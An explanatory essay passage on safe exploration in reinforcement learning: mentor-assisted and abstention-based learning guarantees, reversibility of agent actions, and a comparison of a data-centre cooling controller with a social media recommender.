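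One theoretical result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks a mentor for help on a shrinking share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where advice about one region doesn't help the agent in the others. The agent has to guess in every region where it hasn't asked, and the small risks add up.

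The result improves if the mentor follows a policy simple enough to learn and if advice carries over between similar situations. For example, if reusing advice adds a risk of at most 0.1 times the distance between two situations, then reusing it in a situation 0.02 away adds at most 0.002 to the chance of catastrophe. The agent can then act on what it has learned in familiar situations and ask the mentor in unfamiliar ones. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that the agent eventually avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor, while the share of decisions that require help approaches zero.

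The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extends this to agents that must also earn reward and whose actions determine which situations they face next. They believe theirs is the first proof of its kind for worlds with irreversible changes and infinitely many states. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the share of decisions that need help shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table ignores the constants, so its figures illustrate the trend and are not forecasts.

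| Numbers describing a situation | Share needing help, 1 million decisions | Share needing help, 1 billion decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 50 | 87% | 82% |

With 50 measurements, the mentor would still make most of the decisions after a billion rounds. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is slight in complex settings and that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect existing data could reduce the number of requests. The agent also has to recognise every unfamiliar situation, which no current method does perfectly.

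The most important assumption is that a helper is available. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues write that high-stakes applications should have a helper who is almost always safe, and that without one "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether". This is close to Lambert's ban, but it is based on the lack of a safe helper rather than the difficulty of modelling the domain.

### Learning with a safe way to do nothing

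A system without a mentor can still learn if it can safely decline to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) give an agent an existing policy that works in familiar situations and let it either follow that policy or abstain. Abstaining always earns a reward of 0, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can do unlimited damage.

One algorithm relies on the assumption that rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar. Suppose the policy earns 1 in the most familiar situation, and the reward can fall by at most 2 for each unit of distance from it. The agent still earns at least 0.2 at a distance of 0.4, but it could lose 5 at a distance of 3. The algorithm experiments only within a limited distance of familiar situations, and stops wherever the evidence shows that acting does harm. Its average loss per decision falls to zero if the situations it meets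 keep coming from the same distribution.

This result depends on the agent being cautious. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first one it meets can have infinite expected regret. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can learn safely, and the agent should always abstain. The agent also learns nothing when it abstains, so it can't find out what would have happened if it had acted.

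Many systems have no harmless way to abstain. For a sepsis program, withholding a dose is still a treatment decision, and a car that stops in fast traffic may cause a crash.

### Reversibility as a criterion

These methods rely on a mentor who avoids catastrophe or on a safe way to do nothing, and none of them needs an accurate model at the start. A model that is accurate almost everywhere does not provide the same protection, because it may be wrong about the one untried action that leads to a trap. The simulation lemma doesn't help either, because it requires a limit on the model's error for that action too.

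Before allowing online RL, a regulator could therefore ask whether the operator can undo the worst result of an exploratory action. If not, the operator should have to show who or what would prevent that result.

*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) argues that the cost of undoing an action matters, as well as whether it can be undone. It separates the cheapest recovery that might work from stricter measures. Suppose a company can usually reverse a database change for $100, but 1 time in 20 has to rebuild the data for $50,000. The cheapest recovery costs $100, but the average cost is about $2,600.

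Reversibility also depends on what the operator has prepared. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts AI agents' actions into five classes by how well someone can recover from them, and by default its software asks for approval before actions in the three riskier classes. An action may be easy to undo only if the company using the agent has provided backups. The paper treats reversibility as an addition to limits on severity and authority, because even a reversible action may do serious harm before someone reverses it.

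Help must also arrive in time. A doctor may be able to review a dose every four hours, but no person can advise a trading program ten times a second. At that speed, help has to come from another automatic system or a limit set in advance.

### A cooling plant and a social platform

The cooling trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane nearly met these conditions, because the building's ordinary controller served as both a mentor and a way to abstain.

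The controller's help took no staff time, so the discouraging figures in the table matter much less. At one decision every five minutes, the plant makes about 105,000 decisions a year. If 24 measurements described each situation, the same formula implies that the system would request help on 79% of those decisions. An engineer could not handle that many requests, but with an automatic fallback the building would just save less energy.

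This protection is incomplete. Worn equipment can respond differently to a setting that used to be safe, so familiar readings may be misleading. But the operator could return to the old controller within minutes.

A social platform has no equivalent, because freezing its recommender or switching to a chronological feed would not reliably undo the changes in users and creators.

A suitable mentor is also hard to find. A moderator can help with individual recommendations, such as by blocking a clip that encourages self-harm, but no moderator knows which ranking rule will keep millions of people from becoming more hostile over a year. The system might also fail to ask for help when it should, because each user and clip can look familiar even when the effect on the whole network is new.

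This doesn't prove that a learning feed will cause a catastrophe. Much of the harm from feeds is gradual and partly reversible, unlike a trap. But the platform still can't rely on guarantees that assume a safe mentor or a safe way to abstain. To come closer to the cooling plant's position, it would need a non-learning feed whose effects on users and creators it had already tested, and a way to detect harm before it becomes too hard to undo.
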